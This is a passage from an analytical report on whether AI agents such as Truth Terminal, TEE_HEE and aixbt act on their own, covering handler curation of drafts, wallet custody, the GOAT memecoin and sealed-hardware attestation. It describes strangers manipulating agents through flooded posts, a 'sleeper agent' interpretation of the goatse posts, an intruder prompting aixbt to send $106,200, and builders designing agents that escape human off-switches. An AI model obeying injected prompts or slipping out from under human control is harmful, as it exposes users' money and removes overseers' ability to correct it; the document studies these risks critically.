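A Blockworks writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged the model towards Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who gave the project $50,000 in July 2024, because hundreds of people had been pushing their own tokens at the account. Most of them probably came later, though, and Andreessen spoke first, after Ayrey had posted the model's plans for spending $5 million. Ayrey evidently had some control over which messages reached the model, because he talked of redesigning how they were selected, but there is no evidence that he used it to pick out Andreessen.

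The strongest claims that Truth Terminal acted on its own mostly came from people other than Ayrey. Squiffs called the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", and a widely read post on X described an AI that had become obsessed with a meme and spread it like a virus. Ayrey was vaguer. When Agnew asked him about agents, he wondered whether the agent was the model, the ideas in it or the bot, and said that it did not fit clearly into the usual talk about agents. He did not answer questions from Ettinger's publication.

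### What choosing among drafts can do

If 5% of the model's drafts were prophecies about goatse, and a handler published one whenever he found it, then with 20 drafts to read for each post he would publish a prophecy about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). With five drafts per post, the figure would be 23%, and with sixty it would be 95%.

Followers see only the published posts, so they can't tell how much a handler influenced them by choosing among drafts. If 64% of an account's posts are prophecies, the model could be writing prophecies 64% of the time with nobody choosing. The same share would result if the model wrote them 5% of the time and a handler read 20 drafts for each post, picking a prophecy whenever there was one. If the model wrote them 1% of the time, the handler would have to read 102 drafts per post.

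A handler has even more influence if he chooses partway through a post. Suppose a good prophecy needs three lucky turns, each with a probability of 20%. The model will produce all three unaided in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of its drafts, so a handler who reads five complete drafts has about a 4% chance of finding a good one. If he instead reads the same amount of text in stages, having the model write five versions of each part and continue from a lucky one, his chance is (1 − 0.8⁵)³, or about 30%.

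This arithmetic doesn't show that Ayrey's choices made Truth Terminal what it was. None of the accounts gives the number of branches he usually looked at. If he looked at two, a kind of post that appeared in 5% of branches would make up only about 10% of the posts he chose. The arithmetic also assumes that the handler wants one kind of post and picks it whenever it appears. Ayrey described looking for novelty, which is a looser aim, though it would favour startling posts over dull ones.

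Choosing among drafts doesn't explain the coin talk very well either. If 98% of the drafts promote coins, a handler with 20 drafts has only a 33% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. According to Ayrey, all the drafts promoted coins at that point because of what strangers were feeding the model. The public posts were probably a fair sample of the drafts on that subject.

The origin of the goatse posts is less clear. The chronology on LessWrong reports no mention of goatse in the account's posts from 17 June to 4 July. The first mention came on 8 July, and the subject was constant after that. The chronology presents this as the behaviour of a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden habit that some trigger sets off. But Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the model liked the goatse gospels when he first turned it on. If both are right, the model was writing about goatse in private for three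 weeks while the account published nothing on it. Ayrey may have passed over those drafts, or the terminal's prompt may have led the model to different subjects than his private chats did. He may also have confused the two periods when recalling them months later. Any of these would explain the pattern without a hidden trigger.

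## Truth Terminal's money: the Andreessen grant, the wallet and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal began to attract money three weeks after it started posting. Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024, and in October traders gave it the memecoin GOAT. By the middle of that month people were calling it the first AI millionaire. Even if a language model writes that it has a wallet, a person or a program has to create the wallet, keep the private key and send the payments. Ayrey did most of this for Truth Terminal.

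### The negotiation with Andreessen

On 8 July Ayrey posted the model's ideas for spending $5 million and joked that it was still a prisoner on X. Andreessen shared the post and called for the model's release. Siwei Guai Guai, who followed the exchange day by day, reports that the account replied on 9 July with plans for $5 billion, including $2 billion for land to reforest, and added that it would like to buy Andreessen. Ayrey immediately announced that a bitcoin wallet was ready for the model.

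The account then claimed to be discussing its own purchase and release with Andreessen. He asked whether it hadn't wanted to buy him, and later offered a grant instead of an investment. The account asked for its own computer, because it was running on servers rented from Amazon, along with $10,000 to $15,000 for more training and $20,000 to $30,000 in savings. Ettinger also quotes a request for "a little bit of money as a stipend" for its creator. Andreessen agreed to pay $50,000 with no conditions.

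Ayrey therefore stood to gain from a request that his model wrote. Nothing shows that he suggested it. But if he was reviewing the posts in July, as Siwei Guai Guai reported, he read this one and released it.

Andreessen knew the money would go to Ayrey. He discussed the grant on a podcast in October with Ben Horowitz, his partner in the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) gives a translated and rearranged transcript. In it he describes a real negotiation with the bot but adds that the payment amounted to sending money to Ayrey. He had at first suspected that Ayrey was a comedian writing the jokes himself. Ayrey sent him many chat logs in private messages, and Andreessen concluded that hardly anybody would have had the time to make them all up. The volume of the logs is decent evidence that a model wrote them, but it doesn't show who picked the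 posts, and Ayrey supplied the logs himself. The transcript also gives the account's age as eight or nine months, when it was four.

### The address and the stray word

Andreessen then asked for a bitcoin address. Wallet software calculates an address from a private key, and a few of the address's characters act as a checksum, which catches typing errors. Accounts differ on how Truth Terminal got the address it posted.

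*Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a later Spanish-language article in MDZ, reports that the model made up a wallet address and that any money sent there would have been lost for good. It says Ayrey then created a real wallet, gave the model access to it and corrected the post.

Ayrey gave a less dramatic account at the time. The investing newsletter Moneycessity, in *This AI Just CHANGED Investing FOREVER*, quotes him as writing that the address was real but that he "had to help the little guy" trim the word "reflections" from the end.

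This version is easier to believe. Ayrey posted it during the exchange, and according to Siwei Guai Guai's article from the same month, the wallet was ready before Andreessen asked for an address. MDZ's version also has a technical problem. A made-up address has about one chance in a billion of passing the checksum, so Andreessen's software would almost certainly have rejected it. Andreessen could have lost the money only if the model had copied a real address belonging to somebody else.

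MDZ may have confused an imaginary wallet with a real one. Andreessen recalled on the podcast that the model had described an imaginary "exocortex", an outside brain connected to the internet, with a bitcoin wallet. Ayrey then built a real wallet. Confusing the two could easily have led MDZ to call the real wallet's address imaginary.

The stray word is a small clue to how the post came about. A language model has almost no chance of guessing an address that matches a key, so Ayrey or his software must have put the address into the text the model was reading. The model copied it and, as base models do, kept generating text. Ayrey then cut the extra word. His later statement that Truth Terminal wrote all of its own posts was nearly true, but he had edited at least this one.

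### Where the bitcoin went

Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, then worth a little over $50,000. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can follow coins from one address to the next, but it contains no names. Ettinger reports that whoever controlled the wallet moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. That person could have been selling the bitcoin or moving it between their own addresses, and the ledger would look much the same in either case.

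On the podcast, Andreessen described one purchase, in which Ayrey connected the model to an image generator for $1,000 so that the account could post pictures. This came across as a bargain between the bot and Ayrey, but Ayrey had created the wallet, and he did the work and received the money.

The model probably could not send payments itself. Andreessen and MDZ both say that Ayrey gave it access to the bitcoin wallet, but according to Ettinger, Ayrey was still planning a connection in October that would let the model see how much money it had. More likely, the model wrote that it would pay and Ayrey moved the coins. On 11 July the account posted that it wanted a yacht. When Ayrey answered that $50,000 wouldn't buy one, it asked about cheaper yachts. If the model had held the wallet's key and had a working connection to a payment system, it would not have needed to ask him.

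The account was already talking about a token of its own. Its list of requests to Andreessen included a plan to sell tokens to people who had chatted with it, so that no single party would control it. On 12 July it posted that it didn't want a coin that soared and then collapsed. Ayrey proposed two coins, one called GOATC, and was considering the blockchains Solana and Base. Impostors had already launched tokens in Truth Terminal's name on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin in a few clicks. So Ayrey and the model had discussed a goat-themed token, possibly on Solana, three months before a stranger launched one.

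### Who made GOAT, and who promoted it

In October the account wrote about a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing until it existed. On 10 October somebody used pump.fun to create a token with that name and the symbol GOAT.

Nobody has established who created the GOAT token. *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos, reports Ayrey's statement that neither he nor Truth Terminal created it. Moneycessity credits a particular X user. Andreessen said he didn't know who had created the token and denied any connection to it.

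Blockworks found from Solana's public ledger that the ten largest holders of GOAT had about 10.1% of the supply. Ayrey's and Truth Terminal's wallets together had about 0.3%, all of it gifts. People who secretly launch a token for profit usually keep a large share, so this is evidence that Ayrey didn't secretly launch GOAT for profit. It isn't conclusive, because one person can spread tokens over dozens of wallets or sell them in the first hours.

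The Information, a technology news outlet, says the bot began promoting GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. That claim is hard to reconcile with his public question of 11 October, unless the account was already promoting the coin by then.

Other people were also prompting it. The X user whom Moneycessity names told the account that it needed some GOAT and should make a Solana wallet and post the address, which it did. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes traders as "coaxing" the address out of the chatbot. According to MDZ, Ayrey had also created this wallet, and the model had no access to it. Even Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an enthusiastic article by a blockchain analysis company, says that the agent relied on humans to set up its wallet.

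Traders then sent nearly two million GOAT to the address. Some were fans, and others also sent their own coins, which they wanted the account to mention. Pirate Wires counts thousands of memecoins made in Truth Terminal's honour. One of them, Fartcoin, reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

The model's role was to write posts, which gave the token its name, jokes and endorsement. People minted and traded the token, created the wallet and held its key.

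### Hundreds of millions on paper

GOAT's price made Truth Terminal look far richer than it was. According to Ettinger, the post on X that made the story famous treated the AI as essentially worth $150 million. That was the market value of all GOAT in existence, about a billion tokens at 15 cents each. Truth Terminal's wallet held 1.93 million tokens, worth about $290,000 at that price.

| Date | All GOAT | Truth Terminal's wallet |
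|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2024 | Over $150 million (Protos) | No figure |
| 15 October | Over $225 million (Protos) | About $656,000 (Arkham, on a page updated later) |
| 16 October | Over $250 million (Ettinger) | Just under $500,000 (Ettinger) |
| About 20 October | Over $500 million (The Information) | No figure |
| Peak | $1.3 billion (Pirate Wires) | $66 million, in all its tokens (MDZ) |

Nearly all of the $66 million must have come from gifts other than GOAT, because 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth only about $2.5 million even at the token's peak. For example, 2.5% of all Fartcoin would have been worth $60 million when Fartcoin peaked.

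The wallet's owner could not have collected these sums either. Many memecoins trade against a pool, a program on the blockchain that holds stocks of the token and of money. In the common design, the product of the two stocks must stay the same after every trade. Suppose a pool holds 10 million GOAT and $3 million, which sets the price at 30 cents and the market capitalisation at $300 million. Somebody who sells 1.93 million tokens raises the pool's stock to 11.93 million. To keep the product the same, its money must fall to about $2.51 million, so the seller gets about $485,000 instead of the $579,000 the tokens were worth at 30 cents each. The price drops to 21 cents.

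Larger holders would do much worse. Someone selling 100 million tokens into the same pool would receive $2.7 million for a holding worth $30 million on paper. Real markets usually have several pools and new buyers, so these figures only illustrate the gap between a holding's paper value and what its owner could sell it for.

GOAT's market capitalisation was not Truth Terminal's income. When somebody bought GOAT, the money went to the seller, and Ayrey said he had never traded any. People gave the agent its tokens. As the story spread, one sceptic quoted by Ettinger said, "This isn't trading profits from the original $50k." The people who profited were those who bought early and sold in time. Ayrey told Agnew that many people were making a lot of money from the output of what was basically "a baby".

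### Who held the keys

In October 2024 Ayrey said publicly that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet. According to *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in the online cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, he planned to hand it over to a trust or something similar and leave the holdings alone until then. The same entry describes Truth Terminal as a chatbot that runs its X account "without human involvement".

The 1.25 million GOAT that Ayrey disclosed during the typo crash were apparently his own. Together with the 1.93 million in Truth Terminal's wallet, they come to 3.18 million, which matches the 0.3% of the supply that Blockworks found in the two wallets. Ayrey therefore controlled both his own gifted tokens and the AI's larger share, and only his word kept them separate.

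On 29 October somebody took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote other coins. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the thief was an Australian who was "rugging" people, which means attracting buyers to a token and then selling one's own holdings, and who lost the proceeds in online casinos. Ayrey moved the holdings to new wallets. An X password doesn't give access to a cryptocurrency wallet, but traders were treating Ayrey's account as the best source of news about Truth Terminal, so whoever controlled it could influence their trades.

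Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered Truth Terminal a wallet of its own. The account replied that Armstrong should first explain who Russell was, and asked, "what is Russell’s species?" Protos' *Did ‘AI’ Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* mentions speculation that Russell was Armstrong's dog. The reply did not answer the offer, and Ayrey would have had to set up the wallet in any case.

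In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that, according to Pirate Wires, lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. MDZ calls it Truth Collective and describes it as a non-profit that manages the AI's assets because no legal framework lets an AI do so itself. This should be safer than leaving everything with one person. How independent the foundation is depends on whether the custodians can refuse Ayrey, but neither article names them or explains how they make decisions.

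Ayrey also told Pirate Wires that, in conversation, the model has repeatedly generated offers to give him all its memecoin money. He presented this as a sign of its growing generosity, and he hopes it will one day choose to invest and sit on his board. But he trained the model and controls its prompt, so if custodians treated its text as an instruction, they would be paying the person who shaped that text.

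Ayrey also sold the agent's Fartcoin. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that the sale was private and required the buyer to hold the tokens "responsibly". A private sale avoids pushing down the price by selling a large block on the public market. The headline correctly attributes the sale to the founder, who had custody of the tokens.

The law explains why Truth Terminal can't own a company or sign a lease, but not why it can't send GOAT, because anything that has a wallet's key can send payments from that wallet. Ayrey could have connected the model to a wallet, but he had good reason not to, since a stranger got it to write a post by threatening it with a bathtub and a microwave. MDZ's article opens by describing an AI that earned $66 million and can't spend any of it, and blames a legal system unprepared for an AI that wants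 to be free.

### A story about AI or about crypto

Andreessen Horowitz's page for its podcast, also called *Truth Terminal*, describes an "autonomous chatbot" that writes its posts independently. According to the page, the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, which eventually led an anonymous developer to create GOAT. The order is wrong, because the account had already included the token plan in the list of requests it sent Andreessen before he paid. On the podcast, he and Horowitz used the story to argue that AI agents will need cryptocurrency to pay one another, and to attack American regulators who, in their view, were holding the industry back. Their firm invests in cryptocurrency, though both men said it had no stake in GOAT.

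Arkham headlined its article on Truth Terminal "The First AI Millionaire", but wrote only that it could be on track to become one, with $656,000 in the wallet. Moneycessity went further, insisting that the money belonged to "the AI itself" and that the AI had manipulated people into handing it over. Some commentators thought Truth Terminal was passing a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who had suggested judging AI systems by whether they could make a million dollars. The test is a poor fit here because the money came as gifts from traders who hoped for free advertising, and Ayrey had to create the wallet that received them.

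Protos called it a fake news story. It said that a venture capitalist had given money to a human, both men had played along with the joke, and traders had fooled themselves into thinking that an AI had made a coin. It added that Ayrey could alter the program or shut it down at any time. Andreessen's remark about sending money to Ayrey supports the part about the grant. Other sceptics said that the story was about crypto culture and had very little to do with AI. They argued that people sent the bot tokens because they found it funny, as they had done with jokes about dogs, and that a program that could only write posts had neither planned nor earned anything.

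That account is right about the money, but it leaves out some of the effects of the model's writing. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf by being funny and memorable, and he did build it a wallet and an image generator. A handler's claim that his own agent won him over is weak evidence, particularly when it makes a better story, but the model did invent Goatseus Maximus.

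The AI also mattered to GOAT's buyers, partly because they believed a machine had made the token without help. Blockworks observed that millions of memecoins compete on Solana, and that investors could justify choosing this one because it had been "months in the making by AI agents".

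## The TEE_HEE experiment: proving that no human holds the password

Ayrey had the password to Truth Terminal's X account, so followers had to trust him that he wasn't typing the posts. In 2024, developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and from Teleport and Flashbots, which develop cryptocurrency technology, tried to build an agent that didn't require that trust. They named it TEE_HEE, a pun on the trusted execution environment, or TEE, the sealed part of a processor in which it ran. They described the experiment in a post titled *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, in which the pet rock is the AI.

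### Why a promise is not enough

The developers cited Truth Terminal as an agent that could not prove its independence. They thought a person pasted its replies into X by hand. That may be wrong, but their argument requires only that Ayrey could log in. They acknowledged that the account might have "a very freedom-loving parent", but followers couldn't verify this, which the developers called the "mechanical turk problem".

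A handler who never touches an agent's account can't prove it, because he may have a copy of the password and people can't forget things on purpose. Followers can't detect tampering either. If a handler adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to praise a certain token, followers will see the agent praise it and have no reason to suspect the prompt.

The developers needed a place where they could neither read the secrets nor change the program. Hiding the password alone would not be enough, because a handler who could still edit the program that used it might add a line that publishes whatever he types.

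### Moving the accounts into sealed hardware

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read everything in memory, including passwords, and can change any program. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks the administrator and the operating system from reading or changing it while the program runs. Intel, AMD and Arm have each developed a version. TEE_HEE used Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, a computer imitated in software. The agent's loop and its database of memories ran inside that virtual machine.

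The Ethereum wallet was the easy part because the program generated the private key inside the sealed machine and never sent it out, so no person could have copied it.

The X account was harder, because a person had opened it and knew the password. Changing the password would not have kept that person out, since X offers other ways in, such as a reset link, an app that already has permission to post, or a browser that is still logged in. The program closed them one after another:

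1. The developers gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that nobody had set one up, generated a new password and replaced the old one.
2. In a browser running inside the sealed machine, the program logged in to X and changed that password too.
3. It linked the X account to the Cock.li address, deleted any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended every existing session.
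4. It obtained a token, a string that lets a program read and post without the password. The developers preferred this to having the program keep clicking through X's website, which was more likely to set off X's checks for unusual activity.
5. From then on, it published a post every 30 minutes.

The program had to secure the email account first. Otherwise, the developers could have requested a password reset link by email and got back into the X account.

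An ordinary script could generate and change the passwords, so the language model had no part in the handover. When the developers wrote that the AI had "exclusive ownership" of its account, they meant that the new password existed only inside the sealed program.

X could still have let somebody else into the account, and Cock.li's administrators could presumably have read a password-reset message. The developers noted that agents would not need such a complicated procedure if platforms ran part of their own login systems in sealed hardware. They also mentioned a simpler method, in which the agent signs each post with its private key and readers ignore any post without a valid signature. A human with the password could still post on the account but could not pass the post off as the agent's.

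### What the certificate contains

An outsider can't look inside the sealed machine, so the proof has to come from remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a certificate called a quote. The quote identifies the program by its hash, a short string that anyone can calculate from the program's file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

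| Field in the certificate | What it contains | What an outsider compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A hash of the whole virtual machine and its start-up settings | The hash that the outsider calculates from the published program |
| Report data | The name of the X account | The account on X, and the part of the source code that fills in this field |
| Hardware configuration | The state of the machine's BIOS, the software that starts it up | Versions that experts consider secure |
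| Signature chain | Signatures that lead back to the manufacturer | Intel's public key |

The signatures are evidence that the certificate came from a genuine Intel processor, and the hash identifies the program the processor was running. Anyone who reads the program's code should see that it requests the certificate immediately after resetting the account's password and only then fills in the account's name. A certificate with that name therefore means the program had already locked the developers out.

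An outsider who doesn't read the code learns very little. A dishonest handler could write a program that puts an account's name into a certificate without changing the password, and run it on a genuine Intel processor. The signatures would be valid, and the hash would correctly identify the dishonest program. Most followers can't read code, so they would have to trust someone who has read it.

The developers also made checking harder than it should have been. They asked readers to compare the certificate with the source code and the program's images, but their post has "TODO" in place of links to the certificate and both images. It does link to the machine's measurement near the end.

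None of these fields identifies the person who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes evidence about what software is running from evidence about who physically controls the hardware. Chip makers' certificates normally provide only the first kind. This matters for TEE_HEE because its developers could switch off its machine, so they may have had physical access to it. According to that article and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), research since 2025 has weakened trust in such certificates, particularly for machines that an untrusted person can physically reach.

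### What stayed in human hands

The developers wrote TEE_HEE's code and prompt before the launch. Sealing a program stops its author from changing it later, but it doesn't remove anything the author already put in. The certificate would have been valid even if the prompt had told the model to complain about captivity. Unlike Truth Terminal's followers, TEE_HEE's could in principle read the published code and confirm that nobody had changed it since the launch.

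The language model ran outside the sealed machine. The program sent its questions to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and the developers stated that they were trusting OpenRouter to do this faithfully. The certificate covers the program but not the source of the answers it received. In theory, an employee of the service could have typed TEE_HEE's next post, and the program would have published it. There is no sign that anybody did, but the "mechanical turk problem" had moved to another company's server.

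The developers could also shut the agent down, because it ran on a single machine, and they could presumably block its internet connection. This would stop it from posting but would not let them choose among drafts the way Ayrey could. Each draft travelled from the sealed machine to X over an encrypted connection, so they would not have known what a blocked draft said.

Seven days after the launch, the program printed the account's passwords in a log that the developers could read. They could then take the account back or give it to another AI. Some such release was sensible because a developer who shuts down a sealed agent can stop new posts but can't delete offensive ones already posted. The developers described no similar release for the wallet's private key.

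The release also meant that the proof covered only the first seven days. Posts from the third and tenth days would look the same on X, and the launch-day certificate would still have valid signatures on the tenth. A reader would have to know about the seven-day limit and check the date to notice that a human could have written the later post.

### Whether exclusive custody amounts to autonomy

The TEE_HEE developers claimed that an AI without a certificate proving exclusive ownership of its accounts is "not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet". But an AI can be independent without being able to prove it. Suppose two handlers start the same program on the same day and never touch it again, one on an ordinary server and the other in sealed hardware. The two agents would behave alike, but only the second handler could prove that he had left his alone. The developers had conceded that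 an agent might be independent without proof when they allowed that Truth Terminal's handler might love freedom. A more defensible version of their claim is that outsiders can't reliably tell an agent without a certificate from a puppet.

A valid certificate doesn't rule out a human author. TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes, or 336 times in seven days. A handler could write 336 posts in advance, put them in a program that publishes them in order, and seal the program in the same hardware with the same handover. The program would have sole control of its account but contain no language model. An outsider would discover this only by reading the code.

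Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) distinguish autonomy from sovereignty in *Trustless Autonomy*. They call an agent autonomous if it can perceive, decide and act towards its goals without continuous human oversight, even if somebody could take control of it, and sovereign if nobody can override its decisions. By these definitions, TEE_HEE was autonomous but not sovereign, because its developers could switch it off. Truth Terminal could also have counted as autonomous whenever Ayrey only watched, although he held the password throughout. Exclusive custody is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy in this sense.

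Custody matters as evidence because, if the hardware worked as intended and OpenRouter was honest, nobody at Nous Research or Flashbots typed, picked or approved a TEE_HEE post during those seven days. That is a stronger claim than anyone could make about Truth Terminal or ChaosGPT. The developers could still have prevented a post by cutting the power. Because they had this control and supplied the machine, TEE_HEE would still be at Level 1 on the scale that Qu and colleagues use.

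### Proving each reply instead of locking the account

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) start from a similar complaint, that whoever runs an agent's server can swap the model, edit what it reads, invent replies or hide them. They write that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and they mention allegations that others manipulated outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salaries. Their sources for these incidents are posts on X. One is from the exchange between Truth Terminal and Andreessen, but nothing there shows that Ayrey wrote the model's request for a stipend.

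Their method, verifiable execution traces, attaches evidence to each output. The handler first publishes an identity document that lists the agent's model, the web address of the service that runs it, its tools, and how outsiders can check each of these. A hash of the document serves as the agent's ID, so a handler who switches to a cheaper model can't keep the old ID. While the agent works, the handler's computer records every model reply, tool request and result in an execution trace. A checker accepts an output if each step has a valid proof, the steps fit together and the output appears among them.

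Most agents reach their models over ordinary encrypted web connections, which don't normally leave evidence that would convince a third party. Both ends share the secret that protects the messages, so a handler could write a false reply afterwards and encrypt it as if the company had sent it. Grigor and colleagues use Web Proofs, in which an independent notary helps to set up the connection. The handler needs the notary to complete the connection, but the notary can't read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a code that ties the handler to the exact contents of the exchange. The handler can then reveal the model's reply while keeping secrets such as the API key hidden.

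They compared this with a sealed relay, a trusted execution environment that passes messages between the handler and the company and certifies them. The relay handles the messages unencrypted, so their secrecy depends on the hardware. The table gives the average time in seconds for a 500-byte request and a reply of about 1,000 bytes.

| Model | No proof | Sealed relay | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
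|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Web Proofs become slower as a conversation goes on because the agent resends the whole conversation with each message, giving the notary more data to process. Grigor and colleagues report that a call with a proof typically takes less than three times as long as one without. This is true of the early messages and of the average over 32 messages with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 4.2 seconds against 1.8. By the 32nd message, though, four of the five models took more than three times as long. The researchers suggest having the agent periodically summarise older messages to keep the conversation short.

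A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for an agent that acts a few times a day. Grigor and colleagues tested this with VeriTrade, a trading agent that publishes a proof with each trade. Over 20 runs with each method, its decisions averaged 5.8 seconds with Web Proofs and 4.2 seconds with the sealed relay. They chose Web Proofs for requests to the model, to protect its API key and prompt, and the relay for public market data.

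Mathematical proofs that a model carried out its computation would be stronger, because a checker would not have to trust the company running it. But in these comparisons they were still far too slow for a model the size of Truth Terminal's, which has about 70 billion parameters. Proving one output from a network with 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds.

Web Proofs address tampering but don't lock the handler out of the account. He still has the password and can write a post himself, which readers can detect only by the missing proof. He could also run the model 20 times and publish the most startling reply with a valid proof, since the model did write it. TEE_HEE protected better against this because its handlers couldn't see the drafts.

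The method has no protection against replaying old proofs, so a handler could present last month's reply as today's. A checker also has to trust the notary to keep its signing key secret and the model company to behave as advertised. Grigor and colleagues claim only authentication, which means showing that an output came from the declared agent. They reserve the term "host-independent autonomy" for an agent whose host also can't covertly steer it by manipulating timing or suppressing outputs, and they leave that to future work.

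### What the builders want, and how often they get it

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had experience deploying agents on blockchains or in sealed hardware. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from one Ethereum event. Many interviewees were referred by earlier ones, and nearly all worked in the industry. The study is therefore a good guide to why builders want such agents but weak evidence of how common each opinion is.

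The main motive was distrust of other people. One developer said that traders trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans", so nobody will suddenly sell off the tokens. That trust is justified only if there is good evidence that no human has the keys. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as independently managing its X account and wallet, and say that its supporters trust such agents because no human operator can manipulate them. But Ayrey had the log-ins and managed the wallet.

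Sealed hardware can also leave humans with more control than it seems to. Another developer said that his agent ran entirely in a trusted execution environment and that he couldn't open its email or X account. He also said that updates to the agent require a key, which one person can hold, several people can share, or members of an online organisation can control by vote. Someone who holds the key alone can replace the program, and a certificate issued before the change would describe software that is no longer running.

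The interviewees also worried about having too little control. Followers of a sealed agent don't need to trust its handler, but they still have to trust a language model, which makes mistakes and can be manipulated by strangers. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and produce new agents, people flooded one agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until it wrongly treated the token as its own. A handler could correct the agent's memory on an ordinary server, but not if the agent is sealed and he has no update key.

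A built-in off switch would help, but it would also give control back to a human, which the builders wanted to avoid. Hu and colleagues see this as the central dilemma of such agents. The Spore.fun developers chose an automatic switch that stops an agent when its token's market capitalisation has fallen for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents, but a harmful agent with a rising token would keep running. TEE_HEE's developers avoided the worst of the dilemma by keeping the ability to shut the agent down and limiting the experiment to a week.

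Some interviewees thought the problem was less urgent because most current agents would stop working if somebody cut off their data or their access to a model. One developer believed his team was still legally responsible for its agent because the team controlled whether the agent kept running, even though someone else had launched the agent's coin.

Agents with verifiable independence seem to be uncommon. Of seven platforms for "autonomous agents" that Grigor and colleagues reviewed, four left execution entirely under the operator's control, and none fully solved the problem. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) includes interviews with core contributors to two major frameworks, ElizaOS and Virtuals, and both interviews suggested that genuine autonomous execution was rare. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, but its team said that most only made basic connections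 to outside services. The study doesn't treat the two interviews as representative, but these contributors had little reason to play down their own products.

Public registries don't yet fill the gap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that lets agents register an identity and collect feedback from users. The standard also includes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but the researchers found no confirmed deployment of that registry on a main network. On Ethereum, 53% of registered identities lacked even the web link that should lead to a description of the agent.

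## Products sold as self-running: aixbt, Nate and agents that ask for money

TEE_HEE's developers worked hard to prove that no person could post as their agent. Companies that sell products as autonomous rarely offer such proof, and their customers mostly see only the finished result. aixbt is an X account that comments on cryptocurrency markets, Nate was a shopping app, and iLands is a platform whose agents email strangers to ask for paid work. Their makers advertised all three as running by themselves. Outsiders later learned something about what people controlled, or allegedly did by hand, from a break-in, a criminal inquiry and a series of news stories.

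### aixbt's dashboard

aixbt launched in late 2024 on Virtuals, the framework whose team said that most of its agents only made basic connections to outside services. Traders came to follow its commentary closely. Anyone who holds its cryptocurrency token can also use the AIXBT Terminal, a program that analyses market data and the mood among traders. The agent's reputation therefore gave people a reason to buy the token.

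On 18 March 2025 somebody got into the dashboard that aixbt's handlers used to run the agent. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the intruder queued two prompts telling the agent to send money from its wallet. The wallet lost 55.5 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) rounds the loss down and calls the bot "supposedly autonomous".

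The account's handler, known as 0rxbt, said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that "the AI and X account are fine". The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

0rxbt presumably used "manipulation" to mean a stranger fooling the model through public messages, as traders did when they flooded Truth Terminal with posts about their coins. aixbt's followers had good reason to worry about that, because anybody on X could have tried it. The handlers ruled this out in their explanation, but they also told followers that a person at the dashboard could make the agent pay.

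The break-in gives some evidence about prompting, approval and custody, three of the control points. The handlers could add specific instructions to the agent's standing ones whenever they liked. Either the agent could send $100,000 without human approval, or the intruder could approve the payment from the same dashboard. In both cases, no second person had to agree. The handlers must have had custody of the wallet, since they could move the keys. The intruder apparently didn't need the keys, because telling the agent to pay was enough.

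None of this shows that a person wrote or chose aixbt's posts. Most online services have a control panel, and the handlers might have left this one alone for months. The Block wasn't sure there had been an intruder and described the loss as "either a scam or an exploit". If somebody on the team had taken the money, the public ledger would show the same transfer. The handlers had an interest in saying that their AI had worked properly, so that part of their statement deserves some caution. They had much less reason to invent a dashboard that could override the agent, so its existence is the most believable part of their account.

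### Nate's checkout

Nate was an app that was supposed to complete online purchases for shoppers. A customer who found sneakers on any shop's website could press "buy" in the app, which would then select the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Albert Saniger founded the company in about 2018 and was its chief executive.

On 9 April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment of Saniger for securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a parallel civil case. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York set out the allegations in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* and stressed that Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court finds him guilty.

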